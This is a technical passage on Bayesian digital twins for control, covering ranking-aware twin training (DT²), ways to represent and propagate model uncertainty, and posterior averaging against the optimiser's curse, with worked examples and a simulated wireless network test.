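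1. For each candidate policy, engineers use the recorded data to train a network, Q(s, a), that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They adjust the network until Q(s, a) is close to r + γQ(s′, a′). Here r and s′ are the recorded reward and next state, and a′ is the action the policy would take in s′. This procedure is fitted Q-evaluation.
2. They average Q over the starting states to estimate each policy's return. The differences between these estimates give a target ranking. It is only an estimate, because nobody has run the policies on the real system to find their true returns.
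3. They train the twin to minimise a weighted sum, (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × ranking loss. The main experiments use λ = 0.1.

The ranking loss compares the policies two at a time:

ranking loss = 1 − average of tanh(D/α) × tanh(D′/α)

D is the difference between two policies' returns as estimated by fitted Q-evaluation, and D′ is the difference predicted by the twin. Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and α sets how sharply it does so. Suppose α = 1 and fitted Q-evaluation estimates that one policy's return is 2 units higher than another's. If the twin predicts that it is 1 unit higher, the loss for that pair is 0.27, and if the twin predicts that it is 1 unit lower, the loss is 1.73. When D is close to 0, the loss is close to 1 whatever the twin predicts, so near-ties have little effect on training. To save computation, each rollout stops after a fixed number of steps,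 and Q estimates the remaining return.

The main test used six simulated control tasks as stand-ins for real systems. For each task, Amad and van der Schaar took six policies from different stages of one training run and collected data by running all six. They then trained twins with five kinds of neural network, with and without the ranking loss. The averages were:

| | Conventional training | DT² |
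|---|---|---|
| Regret | 4.08 | 1.88 |
| Rank correlation | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| One-step squared error | 1.21 | 1.41 |

Regret is the real return lost by using the twin's top-ranked policy instead of the best of the six. Rank correlation is 1 when the twin's ranking matches the true ranking and around 0 when they are unrelated. The DT² twins were 17% worse at predicting the next step, but they cut regret by more than half.

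Poor data coverage is very unlikely to explain why the conventional twins ranked the policies poorly, because the data came from those same policies. Limited capacity is also an unlikely explanation, since the networks were large and flexible. The training objective is a more plausible cause, although the comparison cannot show how much of the regret came from errors that compounded over long rollouts.

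The gains varied by task. On Ant, in which a four-legged robot walks, the best conventional twin had a rank correlation of −0.09, no better than a random order, and the best DT² twin reached 0.84. On Hopper, which uses a one-legged robot, regret was almost the same with either method. The average regret also combines tasks whose returns are on different scales, so the tasks with the largest losses dominate it.

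Fitted Q-evaluation on its own did better than DT² on Ant, with a rank correlation of 0.94 and no regret. An operator who only wants to pick one of six policies might therefore not need a twin. Amad and van der Schaar argue for keeping the twin because people can inspect its simulations and reject any that break known constraints.

A second test used a simulated cancer patient and five treatment plans. DT² reduced regret from 59.56 to 26.96, and its one-step error was only 2% higher. On 11 policies not seen in training, regret fell from 95.88 to 49.27, but the rank correlation rose only from 0.40 to 0.50. So some of the benefit carries over to new policies, though perhaps not enough to protect against an optimiser that generates thousands of them, which is a much stronger search than choosing from a list of 6 or 11.

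DT² also does not solve the coverage problem. When the records contain few of the actions a candidate policy would take, fitted Q-evaluation can misjudge that policy, and the twin then learns the wrong ranking. Amad and van der Schaar acknowledge this and suggest that future versions could ignore the target ranking where it is likely to be unreliable.

### Measured gaps between prediction and reality

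*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites work by Jakobi and colleagues from as early as 1995 on policies that do well in simulation but badly in reality. The best-known early demonstration with a learned neural-network simulator is Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball game.

All three causes were probably at work in that game. The search kept whichever policy scored highest in the imitation. The recordings came from random play, so they contained little of what a skilled player would encounter. The network was trained to predict what happens next in the game, not to rank policies. Ha and Schmidhuber did not try to separate these causes, so we can't tell from their result which mattered most.

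Spieler and Behnke report a small gap between predicted and actual returns for a planner that uses a learned model to choose each action as the system runs. At every step, a policy proposes five action sequences and the planner adjusts each one to raise its predicted return. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. They compared the returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which a motor at the middle joint of a simulated two-part pendulum has to swing it upright. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the differences were "quite small", and they conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model.

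They suggest two reasons for the small gap. The planner looked only 15 steps ahead, which left little time for errors to compound. It also planned again at every step from the system's actual condition, so it could correct for earlier mistakes. This version of the planner had no penalty for uncertainty, so such a penalty cannot explain the gap.

The set-up differed from a typical twin in other ways that may matter as much. The model kept learning from data that the planner itself collected, which filled gaps in coverage as they appeared. The search also called the model only 75 times per step, compared with 120,000 times for two earlier planners, so it had fewer chances to find an error to exploit. In tests with a different model, Spieler and Behnke found that planning further ahead or adjusting the actions more times sometimes lowered the real return, and they suggest that an inaccurate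 model may be the reason.

Acrobot Swingup is also a small problem, with one motor to control. In Dog Run, which has 38 action variables, another planner overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them by the end. A small gap between predicted and actual returns is weak evidence that the model ranks actions correctly, since the planner may have rejected better actions whose returns the model underestimated.

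Short horizons and frequent replanning can limit how much errors compound, but they do not prevent an error that appears in a single step. In the small system with the straight-line twin, a planner that looks one step ahead would still choose an action of 1.5. After x fell, it would plan again from the new state and choose 1.5 again. Replanning would break this cycle only if the engineers also used the observed fall to correct the twin.

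## How a twin can represent what it does not know

The straight-line twin gave a single prediction for an action of 1.5, although other curves fitted the records at least as well and predicted very different outcomes. A Bayesian twin keeps these alternatives and assigns each a probability. Engineers can store the alternatives in several ways, which differ in how much computation they need and which systems they suit. They also have to decide how a rollout uses the alternatives, because it is easy to make doubt about the system look like random noise.

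### From prior to posterior

Bayesian fitting starts with a prior, P(θ), which gives the probability of each setting θ of the twin's parameters before engineers look at the data. The likelihood is the probability that a twin with setting θ would produce the recorded data. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the probability of each setting once the data are in. Ruah, Simeone and Al-Hashimi (2022), in *A Bayesian Framework for Digital Twin-Based Control, Monitoring, and Data Collection*, propose this as a defence against model exploitation in twins of wireless networks. Their rule is

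posterior of θ ∝ P(θ) × T_θ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × T_θ(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

T_θ(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability under setting θ, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Each recorded step contributes one factor, so a setting loses probability if it makes the observed steps unlikely. If engineers know a parameter's value, the prior puts all its probability on that value, and the data don't change it.

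Suppose the only unknown is the probability p that a pump restarts on command. A uniform prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If the pump restarts in both of two trials, the likelihood is p², which is highest at p = 1, so the best-fit model predicts that the pump always restarts. The posterior density, 3p², has a mean of 75% and leaves a 5% chance that p is below 37%.

| Records | Best fit | Posterior mean | 5% quantile |
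|---|---|---|---|
| 2 restarts in 2 trials | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 20 restarts in 20 trials | 100% | 95% | 87% |

The best fit is the same in both rows, so an optimiser that uses it can't distinguish a well-tested pump from a barely tested one. Suppose another pump restarted in 19 of 20 trials. The best-fit model puts its success rate at 95% and ranks it below the pump with two successes in two trials, which it puts at 100%. The posterior means are 91% and 75%, which reverses the order. A best-fit model therefore has no protection against the optimiser's curse when many options are barely tested.

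The posterior mean depends on the prior, especially when data are scarce. A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the records, so after two successes in two trials the mean is 75%. Adding half a success and half a failure instead gives 83%. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the two means are 95% and 98%.

For a physics-based twin with two or three unknown constants, a computer can multiply the prior by the likelihood at every point on a grid of values. For the uncertain pump exponent in Jadhav and Liu's cooling model, the posterior would show how probable each value is, given the records. With more constants, the grid becomes too large, so engineers use Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that moves randomly through the possible combinations of values and visits each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

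A posterior covers only the parameter settings that the twin's equations allow. The straight-line twin's only parameter is its slope, and with plenty of data the posterior would concentrate around 0.85. The twin's prediction for an action of 1.5 would then have little uncertainty but still be wrong. This is model discrepancy, error that remains even at the best parameter setting. The more flexible models below reduce this risk.

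### Counting transitions in small systems

If a system has few states and actions, the twin can be a table of transition probabilities, with one row for each state-action pair. A Dirichlet prior gives every possible next state in a row a starting count. Each transition observed in the real system adds 1 to the matching count, and the posterior mean of each probability is its count divided by the row's total.

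Suppose the next temperature can be lower, the same or higher, and each outcome starts with a count of 1. In nine trials of a fan setting, the temperature falls twice, stays the same seven times and never rises. The counts become 3, 8 and 1, so the probability of a rise is 1/12, or 8%. A best-fit table would set that probability to zero, and a policy could then rely on the temperature never rising. After 90 trials in the same proportions, the probability of a rise would fall to about 1%.

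This method gives the exact posterior, and Ruah and colleagues note that it needs no more parameters than an ordinary table. But the table can need too many rows. Luo and colleagues' chiller plants have 50 sensor readings, so there would be about 10¹⁵ states even if each reading could only be "high" or "low". The counts also don't generalise across rows, so a row without trials stays at its prior however much data the neighbouring rows contain.

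Ruah and colleagues shrink the table by splitting the state into parts, such as the queue of data at each device and the quality of each radio link. Each part has its own table, which includes only the variables that directly affect it. For instance, a device's next queue length may depend on its current queue, the state of the radio link and the actions of devices that share its base station. Counting suits twins like this one, where engineers know which parts interact and each part has only a few states.

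### Gaussian processes for smooth systems

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, so it can represent doubt about the shape of a relation as well as about a few constants in it. The engineer chooses a kernel, k(x, x′), which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs go together. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how far a measurement remains informative. Suppose a twin has to predict the change in a room's temperature at each fan speed. Before any data, the prediction is 0 with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and ℓ is 10 percentage points of fan speed. The engineers take one measurement, y, at a speed of 50%, with a noise variance of 0.01. At any other speed x, the posterior is then

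mean = k(x, 50) × y/1.01

variance = 1 − k(x, 50)²/1.01

The standard deviation is 0.1 °C at a speed of 50%, 0.8 °C at 60% and almost 1 °C at 80%. Far from the data, the uncertainty returns to its starting level. If engineers had replaced the straight line with a Gaussian process with a length scale of 0.3, its prediction for an action of 1.5 would have been very uncertain, because that action is more than three length scales beyond the recorded range.

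With more measurements, the number 1.01 in the formulas becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each measurement, and the computer has to invert it. Doubling the number of measurements makes the inversion take about eight times as much computation. At 300 records a day, the rate at Luo and colleagues' plants, the matrix for one year of data would have 12 billion entries. Approximations can reduce the computation.

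*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) compared Gaussian processes with neural networks on four simulated control tasks. The best Gaussian-process method did slightly better than the paper's own neural-network method on the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, but it was too slow to run on the other three. Common kernels also assume that the function is smooth, but a robot's motion changes abruptly when its foot hits the ground. Gaussian processes suit twins with few variables, gradual responses and little data.

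### Neural networks with uncertain weights

A neural network has thousands or millions of parameters, called weights, and nobody can compute its exact posterior. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q, and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows. In the usual version, which Ruah and colleagues recommend for larger twins, q treats every weight as an independent normal variable with its own mean and standard deviation. Training then minimises a quantity called the free energy:

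free energy = average over θ drawn from q of [−log P(D | θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is small when networks drawn from q fit the data D well. Minimizing this term alone would concentrate q on the best-fit weights. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(θ)/P(θ)) over draws from q. It is zero when q equals the prior and grows as q moves away or narrows, so q becomes more confident only where the better fit to the data outweighs this penalty. If q could take any form, the distribution with the lowest free energy would be the exact posterior.

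Each weight needs two numbers instead of one, so the twin has twice as many parameters to train as an ordinary network of the same design. Treating the weights as independent is a more serious problem. The data often determine a combination of two weights while leaving each of them uncertain. If the true posterior is normal and two weights have a correlation of 0.99, the best independent approximation gives each a standard deviation only 14% of the correct size.

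This weakness may affect control. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) measures how much of the uncertainty in networks fitted to three small test problems is epistemic, and compares the results with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow and accurate form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Ordinary variational inference split the uncertainty differently from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while a variant that minimises another measure of distance came close to it. Variational inference is therefore most attractive when a twin is too complex for a Gaussian process and memory allows only one network.

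### Ensembles of probabilistic networks

An ensemble avoids distributions over weights. Engineers train several ordinary networks on the same problem and treat each as one plausible model. In a probabilistic ensemble, every network predicts both a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next state. For a single state variable, training minimises the average over the recorded steps of

(s′ − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

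Predicting a larger variance reduces the first term's penalty for errors but increases the second term. Where the squared error averages 0.25, the loss is lowest at σ² = 0.25. The predicted variance therefore estimates the system's own randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty.

A single network of this kind does not represent epistemic uncertainty because training picks one set of weights, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Its predicted variance can also be arbitrary in conditions the data don't cover. The ensemble represents epistemic uncertainty through disagreement among its members, which tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. The members start from different random weights, and Chua and colleagues also trained each on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the records.

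Chua and colleagues' method used only five networks and matched a leading model-free algorithm at making a simulated two-legged robot run, with an eighth of the data. They also tested versions that left out one or both kinds of uncertainty. Probabilistic ensembles, which kept both, did best on every task except the pole and cart, and single networks without a predicted variance did worst.

By 2026 probabilistic ensembles had become a standard choice for learned dynamics. Frauenknecht and colleagues call them particularly successful and say that researchers moved away from Gaussian processes as they took on more complex systems. Outside control, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes ensembles as the leading practical method for large models, although their memory use grows in proportion to the number of members.

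Five members may be too few when rollouts are long. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained policies from fixed datasets, often with rollouts of several hundred steps, and varied the size of the ensemble. These are their average scores, where higher is better:

| Tasks | 100 members | 20 members | 5 members |
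|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, first benchmark (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Walking and running, second benchmark (9) | 64.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| Robotic hand (3) | 42.2 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| Maze navigation (4) | 43.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 |

The comparison probably favours the largest ensemble, because Ni and colleagues tuned their other settings with 100 members and kept those settings for the smaller ensembles. Five members may still be enough for a twin that only has to predict a few steps ahead. Ensembles suit complex systems with plenty of data, particularly if engineers already have a working network and the resources to train several copies of it.

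### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Researchers disagree about whether the members of an ensemble count as draws from a posterior. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which uses ensembles to study uncertainty about El Niño, describes both sides. A posterior over network weights has many separate peaks, and training takes each member to one of them. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that averaging the members therefore approximates averaging over the posterior. Critics reply that the members sit only at the peaks, so even an infinite ensemble would not reproduce the true posterior.

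In the pump example, both restart trials succeeded, so every bootstrap sample contains only successes. Every best-fit member would therefore put the restart probability at 100%, and the ensemble would show no disagreement however many members it had. The posterior still gives a 5% chance that the probability is below 37%.

Neural networks get extra variety from their random starting weights, which can make up for this. In a small test by Ni and colleagues, a controller had two options, and the records covered only one. The ensemble's members disagreed about ten times as much over the unrecorded option as over the recorded one. But training doesn't determine how large this disagreement should be, so an ensemble can still be overconfident.

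*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) offers a third reading, that ensembles are Bayesian but learn their prior from the data. It also reports an opposing result, that ensembles are Bayesian only if their members train together with an added term that rewards diversity. These changes to training have brought little benefit in practice. According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, ensembling methods proven to converge to the posterior don't outperform plain ensembles, which outperform variational inference.

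Regardless of how the dispute is settled, an ensemble's averaged prediction is guaranteed to score at least as well as its members do on average under the usual scoring rules. Suppose two members give an event probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the event happens. Their logarithmic losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20, while the averaged prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69. This is a reason to use an ensemble for prediction, but it doesn't show that the members' disagreement reliably measures error, which matters more for control than whether the ensemble is called Bayesian.

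### Separating ignorance from randomness

With several plausible models, engineers can divide the uncertainty of a prediction into its epistemic and aleatoric parts. One measure of uncertainty is entropy. For an event with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when p is 50%. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, since that is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which model was right. The epistemic part is the difference:

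epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

Suppose two equally probable models predict whether a pump will restart:

| Predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both pairs average 50%, so a controller that receives only the average would treat them alike. In the first pair, the models' predictions conflict, and a few trials of the pump would show which model is more accurate. In the second pair, both models put the probability at 50%, so further trials would not help and the controller has to plan for both outcomes.

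Variance divides in a similar way. If two models predict 20 °C and 24 °C, each with a variance of 1, the epistemic variance is the variance of the two means, which is 4. The aleatoric variance is 1, and the total is 5. Some methods, including that of Ni and colleagues, use only the disagreement between the means.

Depeweg and colleagues applied this split to the control of systems with complex noise. An earlier paper, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017), had already used it to derive a risk measure for control, and they credit McAllister with a related split for Gaussian processes in 2016. They also connected epistemic uncertainty to the gap between a twin's predictions and reality. If the real system is a random draw from the posterior, the epistemic variance of the cost at each step equals the expected squared difference between the cost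 the twin predicts and the real average cost.

Only the epistemic part indicates that the optimiser may be relying on the twin's errors. A wind turbine in gusty weather can have a large aleatoric variance even if the twin predicts the distribution of its behaviour perfectly. A controller might still avoid the gusts because they cause wear, but that is a choice about risk, not a sign of distrust in the twin. The difference also matters when engineers gather data. Chua and colleagues point out that, without this distinction, an algorithm looking for informative actions could keep choosing noisy ones from which there is nothing left to learn.

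Depeweg and colleagues added a penalty to the predicted cost, with separate weights for epistemic and aleatoric variance, and tested it using simulators in place of real systems. On a benchmark modelled on industrial plants, a policy trained without any penalty had high real costs, and the gap between its predicted and real costs widened after about 20 steps. Penalising only the epistemic variance brought predicted and real costs close together and lowered the real cost, but adding an aleatoric penalty made performance worse. On a wind-turbine simulator, the best policies also avoided noise, which Depeweg and colleagues attribute to the effect of turbulence on costs. No single weighting worked best for both systems, so penalising only the total variance would have suited at least one of them poorly.

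Epistemic uncertainty also reflects more than the distance to the nearest recorded state. On the industrial benchmark, a penalty based on that distance produced a worse trade-off between cost and prediction error. In another test, uncertainty was highest where the system jumped back to its starting edge whenever it crossed a boundary, even though another region had less data. A model needed more data to learn this abrupt behavior.

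### Carrying uncertainty through a rollout

A rollout has to combine the plausible models over many steps. The simplest method feeds the average prediction back into the twin at each step, which discards the uncertainty. Moment matching instead replaces the spread of simulated states with a single normal distribution after each step. If half the models predict 20 °C and half predict 30 °C, the next step starts from a distribution centred on 25 °C, a temperature that none of them predicts. Chua and colleagues found moment matching competitive on simple tasks but unreliable on the running robot.

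Most methods instead simulate many rollouts using randomly drawn models. They can draw a new model at every step or keep one model for the whole rollout. Both options give the same distribution for the first step, but the results differ after that.

For the pump with two successes in two trials, a rollout might include ten restarts. If the twin draws a new value of p from the posterior for each restart, each one succeeds with probability 75%, independently of the others. If it draws p once and keeps it for the whole rollout, a high p tends to produce repeated successes and a low p repeated failures.

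| Result of ten restarts | New draw each time | One draw kept |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 6% | 23% |
| All fail | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 300 |

The real pump has one restart probability, so the second column correctly describes what the engineers know. Redrawing the probability at each step treats their uncertainty as independent noise, which largely cancels over many steps. This greatly understates the risk that the twin is wrong in the same direction every time, an error that an optimiser can exploit.

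Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, demonstrate the effect with a system that has one state variable:

next x = 0.95x + θ + w

Here w is fresh random noise at each step, with a standard deviation of 1, and θ is an unknown constant, which could represent a steady heat leak into a cooled room. x settles around 20θ. If the engineers' uncertainty about θ also has a standard deviation of 1, the long-run spread of x is about 20 when each rollout uses a single θ throughout, but only 4.5 when the twin redraws θ at every step.

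Redrawing also exaggerates the spread relative to the real system. That system has one fixed θ, so its own noise makes x vary with a standard deviation of only 3.2 around its long-run average. The redrawn rollouts vary more than that, and around the wrong centre unless θ is 0. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) show that redrawn rollouts spread out faster than the real system's trajectories, and propose a method called Infoprop that removes the excess spread. This criticism is compatible with that of Hewing and colleagues, who compare the redrawn rollouts with everything the engineers consider possible rather than with the one real system.

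Despite these problems, Frauenknecht and colleagues report that most recent methods still redraw at every step, perhaps because the choice often makes little difference on standard tests. Chua and colleagues tried both versions and found that how uncertainty was propagated through the rollout mattered less than which model was used. But their controller replanned after every action, which limits how far errors compound. A policy trained on long rollouts and then run without replanning would probably be more exposed to compounding errors. Ni and colleagues keep one ensemble member throughout each rollout, arguing that the Bayesian objective requires it, but they don't report a comparison with redrawing.

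Keeping one model throughout a rollout requires no extra computation with an ensemble, since the twin only has to store which member it drew. Keeping one model also lets the twin's users split a rollout's uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Depeweg and colleagues draw several sets of network weights and run several rollouts with each. The variance between the sets' average costs is epistemic, and the variance among rollouts with the same weights is aleatoric.

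With a Gaussian process, keeping one model means keeping one function, and a computer can't store a function's value at every input. An exact method generates values only where the rollout goes and treats each one as a new data point for all later steps. The computation required grows with the cube of the rollout's length. Hewing and colleagues also build approximate functions by adding simple curves with random weights, which makes the computation grow only in proportion to the length. Ten curves gave nearly perfect results in their small examples, but complex systems typically need hundreds or thousands. *Exact Inference for Continuous-Time Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2023) extends this approach to systems that change continuously in time.

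Keeping one model throughout a rollout also assumes that the real system does not change during that time. This is reasonable for a day of cooling but less so for a year, because pumps wear and filters clog. For long simulations, engineers can let the sampled parameters drift slowly, so that an error persists for many steps but not forever.

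## Choosing the policy that does best on average over plausible models

With many plausible models available, engineers can test each policy in all of them and choose the one with the highest average return, counting each model in proportion to its posterior probability. The quantity to maximise is the posterior expected return:

posterior expected return of π = average of J_θ(π) over parameter settings θ drawn from the posterior

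Here J_θ(π) is the return of policy π in a twin with parameters θ. A computer estimates the average by drawing many models and running a rollout in each. Smith and Winkler proposed averaging value estimates in the same way to remedy the optimiser's curse. Under the right conditions, this removes the curse completely, but only on average over many systems.

### Why the average does not disappoint

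The argument has four premises:

1. The prior is right. If it gives a probability of 10% to chillers with a certain fault, then one in ten such chillers has that fault.
2. The real system is among the models considered, so some setting of the twin's parameters reproduces it exactly.
3. The inference is exact, meaning that the computer uses the true posterior and not an approximation.
4. The operator ranks policies by posterior expected return and uses the winner's figure as the forecast.

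Suppose the operator has received the data and the optimiser has chosen a policy. The operator doesn't know which system produced the data, but by the first three premises the posterior gives the correct probability of each candidate. The policy's real return, averaged over the candidates and weighted by those probabilities, therefore equals the forecast, which is the posterior expected return. This holds for every dataset the operator might have received, so the average disappointment is zero.

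*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this proof and also shows that ranking by posterior mean yields a real return at least as high, on average, as ranking by the raw estimates. The first three premises ensure that the forecast is unbiased for whatever policy the optimiser picks, while the fourth ensures that it picks a good policy.

The argument holds for any number of policies. With raw estimates, the average disappointment grew from 1.54 for ten equally good policies to 4.86 for a million. With posterior means, it is zero in both cases, so searching over more policies does no harm as long as the premises hold.

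The raw estimates in that example disappoint and posterior means do not, although both are unbiased, because they are unbiased in different senses. A raw estimate is right on average over the datasets that one system could produce, while a posterior mean is right on average over the systems that could have produced one dataset. An operator choosing a policy has one dataset and does not know the system, so the average over systems is the relevant one. Smith and Winkler call this "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader quotes under the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

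The guarantee applies to the average over many systems, not to any single system. If a company used the method on 1,000 chiller plants that matched the prior, the forecasts would be right on average, but some plants would do much worse than forecast, and the company could not tell in advance which ones.

A control policy also makes many choices, and the curse applies to each. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues studied this case in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler. In their problem, chance leads to one of several situations, and the decision-maker then chooses between two options. Taking the higher estimate in every situation overstates the value of the whole plan. If the two options are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the overestimate is 0.56 per situation. Over 100 such choices, it would add up to 56 before discounting.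 They tried two corrections, one of which was Bayesian.

### How the ranking changes

Suppose that, before seeing any data, the operator expects the true returns of policies to follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the twin's estimate for a policy is v, with an error of standard deviation σ, then

posterior mean = v/(1 + σ²)

The larger the error, the closer the posterior mean is to the prior mean of 0.

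| Policy | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Poorly covered by the data | 2.2 | 2 | 0.44 |

Ranking by posterior mean instead of raw estimate moves the well-tested policy ahead of the poorly covered one. If the errors were equal, every estimate would shrink by the same factor and the order would stay the same. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* expected this to be the usual case, with the correction lowering the forecast but rarely changing the decision. In a digital twin, however, uneven coverage often makes the errors very unequal.

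The gain from the correction shows up when the operator makes the same kind of choice many times. Suppose each choice is between two policies whose true returns come from the prior, and the twin's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for one and 2 for the other. The averages are:

| Operator ranks by | Forecast for the chosen policy | Its real return |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.00 | 0.32 |
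| Posterior mean | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| True return | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The Bayesian operator's average return matches the forecast and is higher than that of the operator who trusts raw estimates. But it is still 0.16 below what perfect knowledge would give, because a forecast that is right on average does not guarantee the right choice. In the first table, the poorly covered policy has a 22% chance of being the better one.

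*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes the overestimate of the winner from regret, the loss from not choosing the best option. It finds that the best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker cares about. Under the four premises, the two aims do not conflict. The operator's choice does not affect the return of the best possible policy, so the policy with the highest expected return also has the lowest expected regret. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) gives this result for one-step decisions.

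*Meta-analysis with a single study* uses simulated trials to examine a related kind of selection. It compares two estimates of a trial's effect after keeping only the statistically significant trials, which tend to be those whose errors exaggerated the effect. The unbiased estimate overstated the size of the effect by 0.21 on average, while the Bayesian one understated it by 0.01. This supports the theory, but a search through thousands of policies selects much more strongly than a significance test does.

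### Where the prior comes from

Smith and Winkler place the prior on the value of each option. A Bayesian twin places it on the system's parameters instead, and rollouts turn it into a distribution over each policy's return. This suits engineers, who usually know more about how a pump behaves than about how policies' returns are distributed. Placing the prior on parameters also accounts for the errors that similar policies share, because each sampled model gives those policies nearly the same return.

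Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the prior still needs a source. One argued that the corrected estimates rest on prior estimates and might even hide old mistakes. The objection is sound because it questions the first premise. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) sets the same condition. It finds that decisions based on a single best-fit model are prone to disappointment, while the posterior average reliably estimates performance if both the prior and the family of models are valid.

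Engineers can learn part of the prior from data. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which shrinks each estimate towards a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of all the estimates. On a wind farm, engineers could use the records of the other turbines to learn how much turbines of the same type differ, and so how far to trust an unusual estimate for one of them. Ruah and colleagues suggest that the prior can also reflect the results of earlier rounds of data collection.

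A very wide prior barely shrinks the estimates, so the operator ranks policies almost as if there were no correction, even though such a prior might look cautious. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains why this does not contradict the proof. If true returns varied as much as the prior assumes, they would lie so far apart that the twin's errors would seldom change their order. When the prior is wider than the actual spread of returns, part of the curse remains. Suppose the twin's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the true returns of ten policies have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the prior assumes 1. The winner's raw estimate will average 1.72, its Bayesian forecast 0.86, and its real return 0.34.

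### Averaging over too few models

A computer can only average over a finite number of sampled models. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that choosing the policy with the best average over a finite sample brings back the optimiser's curse.

Suppose ten policies all have a posterior expected return of 0, and their returns vary independently from one plausible model to the next with a standard deviation of 1. If each policy's return is averaged over five drawn models, the expected value of the highest of the ten averages is 0.69. With 100 models, it is 0.15. This may be one reason larger ensembles did better in the tests by Ni and colleagues.

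The remedy is to choose the policy with one set of models and forecast its return with a fresh set. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that a forecast from an independent, unbiased set of estimates is not too high on average. Drawing fresh models takes little computation when the twin is a table of transition counts, but engineers would have to train new members for an ensemble of neural networks. The fresh set corrects the forecast but does not improve the choice of policy, and it cannot reveal an error that every model in the posterior shares.

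### A test on a simulated wireless network

Ruah and colleagues tested posterior averaging on a network of four sensing devices that send data packets to one base station over a shared radio channel. In each time slot, a device either transmits or stays silent. If one device transmits, its packet always arrives. If two transmit, one packet arrives with probability 80% and both with probability 20%. If three or four transmit, none of the packets arrive.

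Each device can store one packet and produces a new one in each slot with probability 40%. If the old packet has not got through by then, the new one replaces it, which counts as an overflow. The devices form two pairs, and the members of a pair never produce packets in the same slot. On average, the devices produce 1.6 packets per slot, but the channel can carry at most 1.2, so some losses are unavoidable. A good policy has to keep the devices from transmitting too often at the same time.

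The devices cannot communicate with each other. Each one observes only its own store, whether it has just produced a packet, and whether its last transmission got through. Its policy also receives the slot's position in a repeating cycle of four, so the devices can take turns. The reward is 50 for a delivered packet, −50 for an overflow, and −1 for any other result. The discount factor is 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 slots.

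The twin has the correct rules for the packet stores and the pairs. It has to learn 16 independent probabilities, which describe how often the devices produce packets and how many packets get through when one, two, three or four devices transmit. Ruah and colleagues gave it records of up to 20 slots of random transmissions and computed an exact posterior with Dirichlet counts.

They then trained the four policies inside the twin, drawing a new model from the posterior from time to time. A central neural network estimates the return from the state of the whole network and the actions of all four devices. To judge one device's action, the algorithm compares this estimate with the average estimate over the actions that device's policy might choose, holding the other three devices' actions fixed. It then makes actions with above-average estimates more likely. After training, each device runs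 its own policy without the central neural network.

For comparison, Ruah and colleagues trained policies in a twin that used only the single most probable parameter setting. They also trained policies directly on the simulated "real" network to see what performance was achievable.

With ten slots of data, the Bayesian twin's policies delivered 20% more packets than the best-fit twin's, averaged over 50 repetitions of the whole process. With ample data, both twins' policies did about as well as those trained on the real network. We would expect this pattern if the best-fit twin's policies were exploiting errors caused by scarce data. Data was scarce only briefly because a system with so few unknowns needs little of it, but a larger network could have gaps in its records for much longer.

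#### Forecasts, alarms and data collection

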